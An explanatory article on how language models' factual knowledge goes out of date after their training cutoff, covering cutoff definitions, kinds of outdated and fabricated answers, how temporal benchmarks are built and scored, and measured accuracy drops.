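# How language models' factual knowledge goes out of date after their training cutoff

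## What a training cutoff is and how a model's facts go out of date

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. It answers factual questions using what it learned from a very large collection of earlier writing, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. Office holders, prices, records and laws keep changing after that date, but the model isn't updated to match. If someone asks who coaches a football club, the model may name a coach who left years ago, in a sentence as fluent as a correct answer.

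"The cutoff" can mean several different dates, and a model may get a changed fact wrong for reasons other than the change.

### Training, prompts and closed-book answers

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of numbers that together determine which piece of text it produces next. Developers set these numbers in two phases. During pretraining, the model predicts each piece of text in web pages, books, news and reference works from the pieces before it, while an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. The model learns that Mark Carney ran the Bank of England in 2014 because many documents mention it, not because someone typed it in. In post-training, developers adjust the same parameters using sample instructions and people's preferences between rival answers, which turns the model into an assistant that follows requests and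 sometimes declines them.

All of this material dates from a limited period, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues point out in *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of how recent a model's knowledge is. Many of the models they tested lose accuracy in two steps rather than one, so they suspect that facts enter a model differently in different training phases. Developers could keep training a released model on fresh text. But major updates are rare, because the work is often impractical for large models and new material can damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

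A finished model can still get newer information from the text it is given. It may have a search tool, or the company running it may supply a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses a system prompt to give its Claude models the current date at the start of every conversation on its website and in its apps. Programmers who use the same models through the API, the interface for other software, do not get that text, so the model may lack the date there.

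To measure how out of date the facts stored in a model's parameters are, researchers use closed-book answering, in which the model answers without search or supplied documents.

### Facts as a series of holders

"Josh Shapiro is governor of Pennsylvania" is true only while he holds the office. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a fact as a function of time. A fact φ pairs an entity with a relation, such as Pennsylvania and its governor, or Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) and its head coach. Each fact has a sequence of holders, each with a start date and an end date. The correct answer at time t, written a*(φ, t), is the holder whose start date is on or before t and whose end date is after t. This answer stays the same until the holder changes.

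Let τ be the model's cutoff. For that model, the fact has drifted if

a*(φ, τ) ≠ a*(φ, now),

that is, if the answer at the cutoff differs from the answer today. Tom Wolf governed Pennsylvania until January 2023 and Shapiro has governed it since. The fact has drifted for a model with a cutoff of September 2022, and it has not for one with a cutoff of June 2024, so drift belongs to the pairing of a fact with a model. The definition has an odd corner, too. A model whose data ended in the summer of 2020 would name Donald Trump as US president, which is right again today, and the formula registers no drift although the office has changed hands twice.

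The correct answer to a question that specifies a year, such as who headed the Bank of England in 2014, doesn't change over time. Elbadry and colleagues therefore sort answers to such questions using a variant of the rule, which counts a question as drifted if the correct holder for that year took over after the cutoff. They leave out slower or disputed changes, such as a shift in scientific consensus, where one answer didn't replace another on an identifiable day.

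When a fact changes after a model's training cutoff, the model may well have learned the earlier answer, so it can give an outdated answer that was once right but is now wrong. An event that happens after the cutoff has no earlier answer. Pęzik and colleagues built their test from 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have answered accurately beforehand, like who died in a shooting outside a New York City hotel on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare). A model trained before that day can decline to answer, which counts as a refusal, or produce a name that was never right, which counts as a fabricated answer.

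The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Pęzik and colleagues mention that a model asked when George Foreman died (21 March 2025) might reply that he is still alive. His death is an event, but the reply is outdated rather than invented, because the model could have learned that he was alive while that was still true.

A system prompt can supply facts that a model's parameters lack. In the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a suspension of access to two of its models under US export controls. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, the suspension began on 12 June 2026 and ended on 1 July. Both dates fall after the model's training cutoff, so the prompt is its only source for them.

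Willison noticed that an earlier prompt, for Claude 4.6, stated that Donald Trump is president and took office on 20 January 2025. He thinks the model would otherwise have denied this, because of its cutoff and what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the 4.6 models' training data, seven months after the inauguration. If so, the model had text about the new president and Anthropic still thought the reminder necessary. The reminder looks like a patch for a changed fact, but missing data is unlikely to be the only reason for it.

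### Stated, effective and self-reported cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is the training cutoff date its developer publishes. Developers publish it to tell users when answers become unreliable, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that it does not guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. The release date is the firm upper limit because most developers don't change the parameters after that, though an updated system prompt can still add later news.

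Anthropic has published two dates per model. The late-2025 edition of its *Models overview* lists a training data cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The training data therefore extends six months past the point through which Anthropic considers the model's knowledge most reliable. In a 2026 edition, the two dates are the same for one model and five months apart for others. Anthropic's help page, however, gives only one date per model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it lists July 2025, the end of the training data, and omits the reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025.

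A model's knowledge can end earlier than its training data does. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the point where this happens and defined it separately for each source. For Wikipedia, for example, it is the date of the version that the model's predictions fit best. That version can be years older than the newest one in the data, because new collections of web pages contain much old text, including old copies of pages that have since changed. As an example of the harm, the paper describes a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model that has an advertised cutoff of 2023 but learned the 2022 tax code. More broadly, the effective cutoff is the date at which a model's knowledge ends as measured by any test, and it can differ by subject as well as by source.

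Users can also ask the model when its knowledge ends. The date it gives is the self-reported cutoff. Like the model's other answers, this date is a product of its training and can be wrong.

A model can also claim to know or not know a particular fact, and these claims may not match the cutoff date it states. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked several models about US inflation, share prices and interest rates. They offered every candidate value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value". The claim boundary is the date after which a model mostly stops choosing "I know this value" answers, measured as the last quarter in which the rate of these answers stays above half its 2015 to 2020 level.

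For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, these dates are far apart. Meta and the model itself both give December 2023. Qian and colleagues place the model's claim boundary in early 2023 and the end of its actual knowledge of the financial figures in mid-2021. Pęzik and colleagues, who tested it on general news, detect the last drop in September 2023.

### Five kinds of answer

Elbadry and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model's internal activations reveal that a stored fact has gone out of date, so they first had to sort answers by type of error. They asked six fairly small models (2 to 9 billion parameters) 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, and compared each answer with the holders recorded in Wikidata, a public database, as of April 2026. Their examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose cutoff they take to be September 2022.

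| Their label | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | Correct, and unaffected by any later change |
| Anachronism | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | Outdated, although the change came before the cutoff |
| Stale-recall | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Outdated answer to a changed fact, naming someone who had left before the cutoff |
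| Obsolete-current | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | Outdated answer to a changed fact, naming the holder at the cutoff |
| Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Fabricated answer to a changed fact |

The Pennsylvania answer became outdated after the cutoff, since Wolf was correct when the training data ended. Tuchel had already left PSG by September 2022, so the model would have been wrong about the club on the day of its cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues blur this distinction in their main text, where they describe stale recall as naming a holder who was correct during training. Their sorting rules are stricter and apply the label only to people whose time in the post ended before the cutoff.

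The Dynabook answer looks like the other outdated ones, but ageing didn't cause it, because Sharp owned the company well before the cutoff. A newly trained model can make this mistake as easily as an old one, so tests of ageing need control facts, which are comparable facts that have not changed since the cutoff. Ordinary errors can be common. On questions whose answer had not changed, Llama-2 gave 279 correct answers, 130 anachronisms and 1,611 other wrong answers. On the drifted questions, it gave 355 outdated answers and 864 fabricated ones, while the newer Gemma-2-9B gave 127 and 135. Both models are small and now old, so these proportions may not hold for current ones.

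The sorting has some weaknesses. Refusals fall outside the five states. Answers that match no recorded holder, or match ambiguously, count as fabricated, which may inflate that group a little. The dependence on the cutoff date τ is a bigger problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, Elbadry and colleagues use December 2023, Meta's stated cutoff, whereas Pęzik and colleagues detect the drop in that model's knowledge in March 2023. A coach who left in October 2023 would then count as gone before the cutoff, even if he was the most recent coach the model had learned about.

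### An illustration with a constant rate of change

The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how ageing adds up. Suppose that posts change hands at a constant rate of 0.25 a year, which corresponds to an average stay of four years. In any short stretch of time Δt, a post then changes hands with probability 0.25 × Δt, whatever happened before. Multiplying the chances of no change over many short stretches gives the share of posts that nobody new has taken over after t years:

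share unchanged = exp(−0.25 × t).

After 18 months, t is 1.5 and exp(−0.375) is about 0.69. Suppose the model was right on about 90% of the posts at its cutoff, that it keeps giving the same answers, and that the posts it was right about change as often as the rest. It is then right on 0.90 × 0.69, or roughly 62%, of the posts. Of the 38 points of error, 10 were there at the cutoff and 28 come from ageing. Only a comparison with control facts would distinguish the two.

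The expected accuracy depends on which cutoff date one counts from. If the model's effective cutoff is six months before its stated cutoff, a user who counts 18 months from the stated date should count 24 instead, which gives an expected accuracy of 55%.

A constant rate means that a post is as likely to change hands in one week as in any other, but elected offices change hands mainly after scheduled elections. Most US states elect their governors in November of a midterm year, and the winners take office soon afterwards. A model whose knowledge ended in autumn 2022 was therefore out of date on several governors, including Pennsylvania's, by the end of January 2023. A model with data through spring 2023 would have gone out of date much more slowly on the same questions. In the extreme case, if every post came up for election on the same day every four years and half of the incumbents lost,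 the share of posts unchanged after 18 months would be 50% if the period included election day and 100% if it didn't.

Rates also differ between kinds of posts. Suppose half of the posts change hands at a rate of 0.45 a year and the other half at 0.05, so that the average is still 0.25. After 18 months, 72% of the posts are unchanged, close to the 69% from the simple formula. After four years, 49% are unchanged, compared with 37% from the simple formula, because most of the fast-changing posts have turned over by then and most of the slow-changing ones have not.

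## How tests of changing facts are built and scored

Unlike the invented example, a real test has to establish which posts changed hands, when they did, and whether a wrong answer used to be correct. Researchers settle most of this while they build the test. Their choices can change a model's score considerably. On one set of questions, the same model scored 45% when it picked answers from a list and 15% when it wrote its own.

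### One prime minister, step by step

To test a model on who the British prime minister is, researchers first need a question that has exactly one correct answer at any moment. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrow a rule for this from database design in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*. In a table of leaders, the country and the role together must determine a single name on every date, although the name may change over time. "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" satisfies the rule, but "Who leads the United Kingdom?" doesn't, because the country has both a monarch and a prime minister.

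Next they date the fact, using the start and end dates in Wikidata. The recent prime ministers are:

| Prime minister | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Theresa May | July 2016 | July 2019 |
| Boris Johnson | July 2019 | September 2022 |
| Liz Truss | September 2022 | October 2022 |
| Rishi Sunak | October 2022 | July 2024 |
| Keir Starmer | July 2024 | in office on the test date |

An easier way to find changed facts is to compare two copies of Wikidata from different dates. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) used this method to list 327,000 updates between January 2021 and February 2023. But the comparison only shows which facts held on those two dates. *MQuAKE* (2023), which compares April 2021 with April 2023, lists the change of British prime minister as Johnson to Sunak and omits Truss. A model whose data ended in early October 2022 could well answer "Truss", and researchers who had stored only the first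 and last names would count that as a fabricated answer.

A present-tense question without a date, such as "Who is the prime minister?", tests whether a model's knowledge is out of date, because the correct answer changes over time. Adding a date, as in "Who was prime minister on 1 March 2023?", fixes the answer, so the question tests the model's memory of history instead.

In the answer key, the researchers list Starmer as the current answer and everyone else in the table as an earlier one. They need the earlier names to distinguish an outdated answer, such as "Sunak", from a name that was never right.

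These tests also need a control fact, one that has not changed. Giorgia Meloni became prime minister of Italy three days before Sunak took office, and she still held the post on the test date. She is a good control because a model had about as long to learn her name as his.

A model whose knowledge ends in spring 2023 might be asked in late 2024 to name the prime ministers of Italy and Britain. If it answers "Meloni" and "Sunak", the second answer is outdated, because Keir Starmer replaced Sunak in July 2024. The first is a control fact, one that has not changed, and getting it right makes it unlikely that the model is simply ignorant of European leaders. If the model instead names Jeremy Hunt, who was never Britain's prime minister, the answer is fabricated. A single pair proves little, but over several hundred offices, the gap in accuracy between changed facts and control facts is an estimate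 of how much accuracy the model has lost because its knowledge is out of date, provided the two groups were equally easy to begin with.

Not every test has all these parts. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (Margatina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts facts from each quarter into unchanged, updated, new and deleted ones, and the unchanged facts serve as controls. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which covers Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, includes stored old answers and unchanged units. WikiRecentChanges also pairs changed facts with stable ones.

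In one example, Margatina and colleagues asked several versions of RoBERTa, an older language model, to fill in the British prime minister's surname. One version answered "Boris", which counts as an error even though it refers to the same man as the expected answer, "Johnson". The expected answer was itself out of date, because they date the evaluation to October 2022 and Liz Truss had replaced Johnson the month before.

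### Tests built on Wikidata timelines

TempLAMA, an early timeline test, is now mainly of historical interest. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues introduced it in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). They took nine relations, such as employer, head coach and head of government, from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata and kept the 1,000 most frequent subjects for each. They then wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for every year in which a fact held, which produced 50,310 sentences. The correct answer for the British head of government in 2011 is David Cameron, but one of their models, trained on news without dates, answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016.

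TempLAMA dates its questions only by year, so its answer key accepts either Cameron or May as UK prime minister in 2016. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses TempLAMA but keeps only the years with a single correct answer. This removes the ambiguity, but it also removes the years in which a post changed hands. The test can show whether a model connects the right holder with the right year, but it can't detect outdated knowledge in a model whose training data run well past 2020, because all the test's answers predate that model's cutoff.

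*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) replaces the fixed answer key with the current answer and all earlier ones, fetched from Wikidata when the test is run. A response is correct if it matches the current answer, outdated if it matches an earlier one, and "irrelevant" if it matches none of them. The paper tests 24 models on 130 facts about countries, athletes and large organisations. GPT-4 gave the current answer for 80% of them, an outdated one for 13% and an irrelevant one for 7%. For GPT-2, from 2019, the figures were 26%, 42% and 32%.

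This design separates outdated answers from fabricated ones, and it stays current as long as someone fetches the reference answers again. Mousavi and colleagues used reference answers from 18 December 2023, even for models released in 2024. They also didn't separately score facts that changed after each model's cutoff, so GPT-4's 80% score covers both changed and unchanged posts.

One test scores generously, wording each question in three ways and counting the fact as current if any one of the responses is right. A model that names Sunak twice and Starmer once as UK prime minister would pass. This rule measures whether the model has the newer fact at all, not how likely a user is to see it.

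*ChroKnowledge* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter rule than *DyKnow*. It asks each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counts a fact as correct only if all five responses match the answer key. A model that gives the right answer 80% of the time, independently on each try, would pass on 33% of facts under this rule (0.8⁵) and on 99% under the rule in *DyKnow*, which requires only one correct response in three (1 − 0.2³). Real responses to the same question are not fully independent, so the true gap is smaller, but scores from the two tests are still not comparable.

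Their test, ChroKnowBench, has the best supply of control facts among these timeline tests. It contains 8,330 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2023 and 8,302 that could have changed but didn't. It also has similar pairs of sets for biomedicine and US federal regulations, and sets for mathematics and common sense, where nothing should change. For the regulations, Park and colleagues compared yearly editions of the Code of Federal Regulations, blanked out a detail in the text and asked models to fill it in. Between 2010 and 2023, 3,142 of these items changed and 3,142 stayed the same. The regulation items extend the test beyond who holds which post to the wording of rules, but a model may fail one because it never memorised the sentence, regardless of its cutoff.

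Many of the eleven models tested did worse on questions about recent years when they had to write the answer. The decline was smaller or absent when they chose from four options or judged a statement true or false. *ViAdminShift* reports that models tested on evolveQA also often pick the current answer from a list but write an outdated one when they answer freely.

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses timelines for countries, companies, athletes and organisations up to 31 December 2024, corrected by hand where Wikidata was out of date. It tested 15 models on ten kinds of task and marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the answer key. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 79%, and Llama-3.1-70B had the highest among open models, 72%. Both are now well behind the leading models.

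Most of the tasks ask about past dates, such as who was US president on 11 July 2007, so they measure how well a model matches office holders to dates. GPT-4o answered 72% of these questions correctly, and 71% when Zhu and colleagues dated the questions to the end of 2024 instead. This small difference may understate how outdated the model's knowledge was, because the 2024 questions mix posts that had recently changed holders with posts that hadn't, and the combined score could easily hide a larger drop on the changed ones.

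Another task uses questions about impossible dates, such as 2050 or a year before the country existed, for which the correct response is "Unknown". Qwen2.5-7B declined 98% of the questions about 2050 and Llama-3-8B only 2%, so some models will name a holder even for a future date. A further task places a paragraph from the wrong period before the question. The accuracy of five models fell by an average of 48%, relative to their scores without the paragraph, when a question about the past followed a paragraph about the current holder. It fell by 18% when a question about the present followed a paragraph about a former holder.

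### Questions taken from the news

Timelines only cover facts that someone has entered in a database. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Every Saturday the researchers posted about 30 new questions and immediately ran several models on them. They collected 1,470 questions between June 2022 and June 2023. The researchers answered 97% of a sample correctly using Google.

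Because the questions come from the past week's news, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A renewed test is therefore good at detecting ignorance of post-cutoff events but much worse at detecting outdated answers, since most news questions have no earlier answer that a model could have learned. Some questions don't require recent knowledge. When Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, for example, a quiz asked what year the browser first appeared. Kasai and colleagues put the share of such questions at 10% to 12%, and even old closed-book models can get them right.

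Renewing a test also takes a lot of work. Updates to RealTime QA have stopped because of the expense, according to Kim and colleagues. FreshQA's makers update its answers regularly. LLMLagBench and Daily Oracle use dated news reports, so researchers can plot accuracy against the date of the event.

### Correcting for guesses

The 45% and 15% at the start of this section are GPT-3's closed-book results on RealTime QA. GPT-3 got 44.9% right when the questions were multiple choice. When it had to write the answer, 15.3% of its responses exactly matched the answer key. Guessing accounts for part of the gap, and a simple formula estimates how much.

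Let k be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer and c the chance of guessing correctly. The model gets all the known questions right, plus a fraction c of the rest, so its accuracy a is

a = k + (1 − k) × c.

Solving for k gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

With four options, c is 0.25, so a model with 40% accuracy recalls about (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, or 20%, of the answers. Out of 100 questions, it recalls the answers to 20 and guesses on the other 80, getting 20 of those right by chance. On true-or-false questions, where c is 0.5, 40% accuracy would be worse than guessing.

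If every RealTime QA question had four options, correcting for guessing would lower GPT-3's score from 44.9% to about 27%, still well above the 15.3% it scored under exact matching. Exact matching may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently, and a model can often rule out an option without knowing the answer. To make ruling out options harder, Kasai and colleagues replaced one option at random with "none of the above". GPT-3's accuracy dropped to 34.1%, or about 12% after the same correction.

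The formula assumes that a model either has learned the answer or picks at random among all the options. If a model has learned none of the answers but can always eliminate two of the four options, it will score 50%, and the formula will put k, the share of answers it has learned, at one third. With changed facts, the estimate can be too low instead. Suppose the options for the UK prime minister are Starmer, Sunak, Truss and Johnson, and the correct answer is Starmer. A model that learned that Sunak was prime minister will choose him every time. On a test full of such questions it would score 0%, giving a k of minus one third. A negative k therefore suggests that the options include outdated answers that the model has learned.

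### Lasting answers, famous names and faulty records

Most posts keep the same holder from one month to the next, so a model can score well on recent questions by repeating old answers. Sunak was prime minister throughout the 20 months from November 2022 to June 2024, so a monthly test would count that one fact 20 times. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023) calculates that for 71% of TempLAMA's questions, the correct answer is the one that appears most often for that subject, so a model could get most of them right while ignoring the year.

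An overall score can hide a model's failure on facts that have changed. Dhingra and colleagues trained models on news up to 2018 and tested them on questions from 2019 and 2020. None of the models correctly answered a question whose answer had changed after training, but the score of their date-aware model fell only from 29.6 to 22.2 out of 100 because so many answers had stayed the same.

Fame also distorts the results. Mousavi and colleagues chose large economies, star athletes and the biggest companies because they probably appeared in the models' training data. In *EvolveBench*, the average score was 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for organisations. A test of world leaders alone would therefore greatly overstate models' accuracy on most posts. Similarly, if the posts that changed hands are more prominent than the unchanged ones used as controls, the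 test will understate how far the models' knowledge has aged. *MuLan* (2024), a study of changeable and unchangeable facts, lists as a limitation that it is difficult to estimate how often an entity occurs in the training data.

Wikidata itself also has errors and gaps. Zhu and colleagues found that loans made football players' careers chaotic, so they replaced Wikidata's dates for those careers with data from a sports site. Where a start date was missing, Dhingra and colleagues assumed that the fact had been true since the beginning of the period they covered. Park and colleagues fill gaps by carrying the last known answer forward. Their example has Cristiano Ronaldo at Manchester United in 2009 and Real Madrid in 2018, and they fill the years in between with Manchester United. He actually moved to Madrid in 2009, so an answer key filled this way would count the correct answer as wrong for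 eight years.

Comparing two copies of Wikidata also picks up edits that don't reflect recent changes in the world. Most of the differences *MQuAKE* found were changes in classification, such as relabelling the *Encyclopédie* from an encyclopedia to a written work. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) points out that a large share of edits concern earlier periods. An editor may add a mayor long after that mayor left office in 2012, so the date of an edit can't be used as the date of the change.

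The last source of error is the grader. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, while looser methods accept some wrong ones. Dhingra and colleagues gave credit for overlapping words, which would give "Manchester United" half marks when the answer is Manchester City. Researchers now often ask another language model whether a response and the stored answer state the same fact. This method handles nicknames and abbreviations, but the grader may accept a response that only sounds right. Checking only the name can also miss errors elsewhere in the response. Kim and colleagues compared the dates in models' explanations with their database and found that, on average, 21.7% of responses had the right answer but a wrong date.

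### When the answer key is out of date

Many general tests of factual knowledge have a fixed answer key and store no dates. SelfAware, from 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in five popular tests. The paper appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

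The researchers first used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. For each one, they searched the web on 18 and 19 July 2025 and used language models to extract the current answer. A language model then compared the current answer, the test's own answer key and the tested model's response in pairs. The eight tested models came out between July 2023 and September 2024, and all except GPT-4o-mini were fairly small open models.

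In the table, the share for the whole test is the product of the two columns before it. The last column gives the share of time-sensitive questions on which GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer but not the test's answer key.

| Test | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated key, among these | Outdated key, whole test | GPT-4o-mini current but marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 19.9% |
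| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 22.1% |

Depending on the model and test, models were marked wrong despite giving a current answer on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. The share exceeded 10% in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and test. In 70% of the combinations, the models agreed with the current answers more often than with the test's answer key. The effect on a whole test's score is small because most questions aren't time-sensitive. GPT-4o-mini would lose about 2.5 points on Natural Questions and 4.5 on TruthfulQA, which is still enough to reorder models with similar scores.

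Another problem with BoolQ is that each yes-or-no question comes with a reading passage, which can be out of date. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with current answers was 4 points higher than its agreement with BoolQ's answer key, but with the passage it was 15 points lower, because the old text led the model to give the old answer. Seven of the eight models shifted toward the old answers when given the passage.

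The exact percentages are uncertain. Jiang and colleagues attribute BoolQ's high share of outdated answers to its age, but Natural Questions appeared only two months later and has less than half that share. People who checked a sample of the web answers judged about 90% of them accurate. A wrong web answer will usually disagree with the answer key and make the key look outdated. An outdated key can also look current, because the language model doing the web search is told to accept information as sufficient even if it is "not the most recent".

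The Natural Questions figures are implausible, even though the grader agreed with human judges 97% of the time. A model can give the current answer and be marked wrong only where the answer key is outdated, which was the case for 24.2% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini reportedly did so on 24.1% of the questions, which would mean it knew the current answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed. Since it gave the current answer to 37% of all questions, it would have been right on only about 17% of those whose answers had not changed. More likely, the grader sometimes judged that a response matched the web answer but not the key, even though the web answer and the key stated the same fact. If so, the published rates of unfair marking are too high.

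## How far accuracy falls after the cutoff

Published estimates of how much accuracy models lose on events after their cutoff range from about 1 to 26 percentage points, so grading errors of a few points can matter. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions, because a test that offers a list of answers, or asks for a prediction, can hide a lot of what a model doesn't know.

### Text written after training

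The earliest evidence comes from the task used in pretraining, predicting the next piece of text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) criticized researchers for not testing models on text from after the training period, even though people would use them on such text. They argued that language data form a time series, so a model trained on earlier text should be tested on later text. They called the ability to handle later text temporal generalization.

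The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. If that probability falls to 1/25, perplexity rises to 25. According to Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Lazaridou and colleagues found that the perplexity of the language model Transformer-XL kept rising on text from after its training. Dai and colleagues also point out that researchers can't compute perplexity for commercial models whose probabilities are hidden, and that a higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

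*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the makers of EvolveBench) reports a similar test on newer open models. The team divided the total −log p by the number of characters in the text, so that models that split text differently could be compared. Scores stayed about level over time on Wikipedia text but gradually worsened on BBC news. The two sources differ in how much of their new text is about new events. When GPT-4o classified a sample of some 500 passages, it labelled 98% of the Wikipedia text historical and 92% of the BBC text recent. A Wikipedia article on the history of India, for example, may date from January 2017 but contain nothing that an older model hasn't seen elsewhere.

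The models' predictions on scientific papers suddenly improved around March 2024, perhaps because scientists had begun to write more like chatbots. So these scores also depend on style, and only testing a model with questions can show which facts it has missed.

### Recall of world events

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) built the *TiEBe* question set from Wikipedia's yearly pages, which list a country's notable events and cite news reports about them. They collected the pages for 22 countries and for the world as a whole, from 2015 to April 2025. They then had DeepSeek-V3, a language model, write questions from the cited reports. The set has 17,370 questions in English and 6,076 translations into local languages. They told the model to avoid anything likely to change, such as a current death toll, so TiEBe tests knowledge of events rather than of changed facts.

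In April 2025 the researchers tested nine models on the questions. Accuracy was roughly the same for events of 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022, then dropped notably for 2023–2025, the period containing all nine models' cutoffs. Most models also refused far more often on questions about that last period, and refusals count as wrong answers.

The drop alone doesn't prove that ageing is the cause, since the recent questions could be harder. But a comparison of two OpenAI models makes it unlikely that difficulty explains the whole drop. GPT-4.1, with a cutoff of July 2024, scored only 2 points higher than GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, on events before 2023, but 14 points higher on all events together. Questions about 2023–2025 make up 41% of the test, so if every question counts equally, GPT-4.1's lead on them must be about 31 points (0.59 × 2 + 0.41 × 31 ≈ 14). Both models faced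 the same questions, and their cutoffs are the main known difference between them.

A 31-point lead is surprisingly large for nine additional months of data. GPT-4o may have refused to answer more often, or its training data may have included little from the last months before its cutoff.

An event's location affects accuracy about as much as its date. Even on events before 2023, which every model's training period covered, accuracy was at least 20 points lower for nine countries than for the United States, and 40 points lower for the worst of them. Average accuracy also rose with a country's economic output (a rank correlation of 0.73). Ageing can't explain these gaps, and they can make its effects harder to see, because a model that never learned much about the Democratic Republic of the Congo has little accuracy to lose there.

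Comparing countries across all years would mix the two effects, since 81% of the questions about Germany concern 2023–2025 but only 18% of those about Indonesia do. Almeida and colleagues therefore also report results for earlier events alone.

The language of the question made less difference. For 10 of 16 countries, translating the questions changed average accuracy by less than 3 points. The large losses were in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea), though the test has only 59 distinct questions about Papua New Guinea. Qwen2-72B's accuracy fell the most outside English, mainly because it refused to answer more often.

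DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers. It disagreed with a human grader on 11.5% of 200 sampled answers, usually because it was stricter, so the true scores may be a few points higher. Grading error seems unlikely to explain the drop, because it would have to grow sharply after 2022.

### Facts that changed before the cutoff

*When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces evolveQA, a test built from announcements about Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. The questions are about details that changed over time, such as how many AWS regions support Kendra, a search service. For each model, the correct answer is the latest one published before the model's stated cutoff. The test therefore shows how often models fail to give the newer answer even though its source dates from their training period,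 but it doesn't measure how far accuracy falls after the cutoff.

The researchers tested 12 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5-mini, on 717 to 922 questions each, depending on the cutoff. They also wrote control questions about unchanging facts from the same three sources. The 12 models' average scores, in percent, were:

| Source | Changed facts, free answer | Controls, free answer | Changed facts, multiple choice | Controls, multiple choice |
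|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 20.6 | 36.6 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Azure | 21.9 | 35.1 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| WHO | 34.9 | 58.8 | 70.3 | 81.2 |

The paper reports a drop in accuracy of 6% to 31%, measured in percentage points. This range fits the free-form answers about AWS and the WHO, but the results on Azure range from a 27-point drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a slight gain for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 17% of the control questions correctly. The losses can be larger in relative terms. GPT-5-mini's score on AWS fell from 55% on the controls to 30% on changed facts, a loss of nearly half its accuracy.

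Outdated answers made up 23% to 54% of free answers, depending on the model and source, and were more common than answers that had never been right. Telling the models the current date generally didn't help. Naming the exact product, topic and property raised accuracy by up to 11 points, so some of the errors may come from ambiguity in the questions.

Letting models choose from a list of answers raised their average scores on changed facts by 35 to 47 points. Nakshatri and colleagues take this as evidence that the models hold the newer fact but fail to recall it. But multiple choice also raised average scores by 22 to 38 points on control questions about facts that had never changed. This weakens their argument because it means most of the improvement does not come from competition between an old answer and a new one.

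They also checked which option a model chose from the list when its written answer had been outdated. It picked the current answer in 45% of these cases for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for the WHO. If there were four options, correcting for guessing lowers the figures to about 27% for AWS and 10% for the WHO. The corrected figures may be too low, because many of the lists included an outdated answer. On the questions that offered one, GPT-4.1-mini's multiple-choice accuracy was about 15 points lower on AWS and the WHO than over the whole test.

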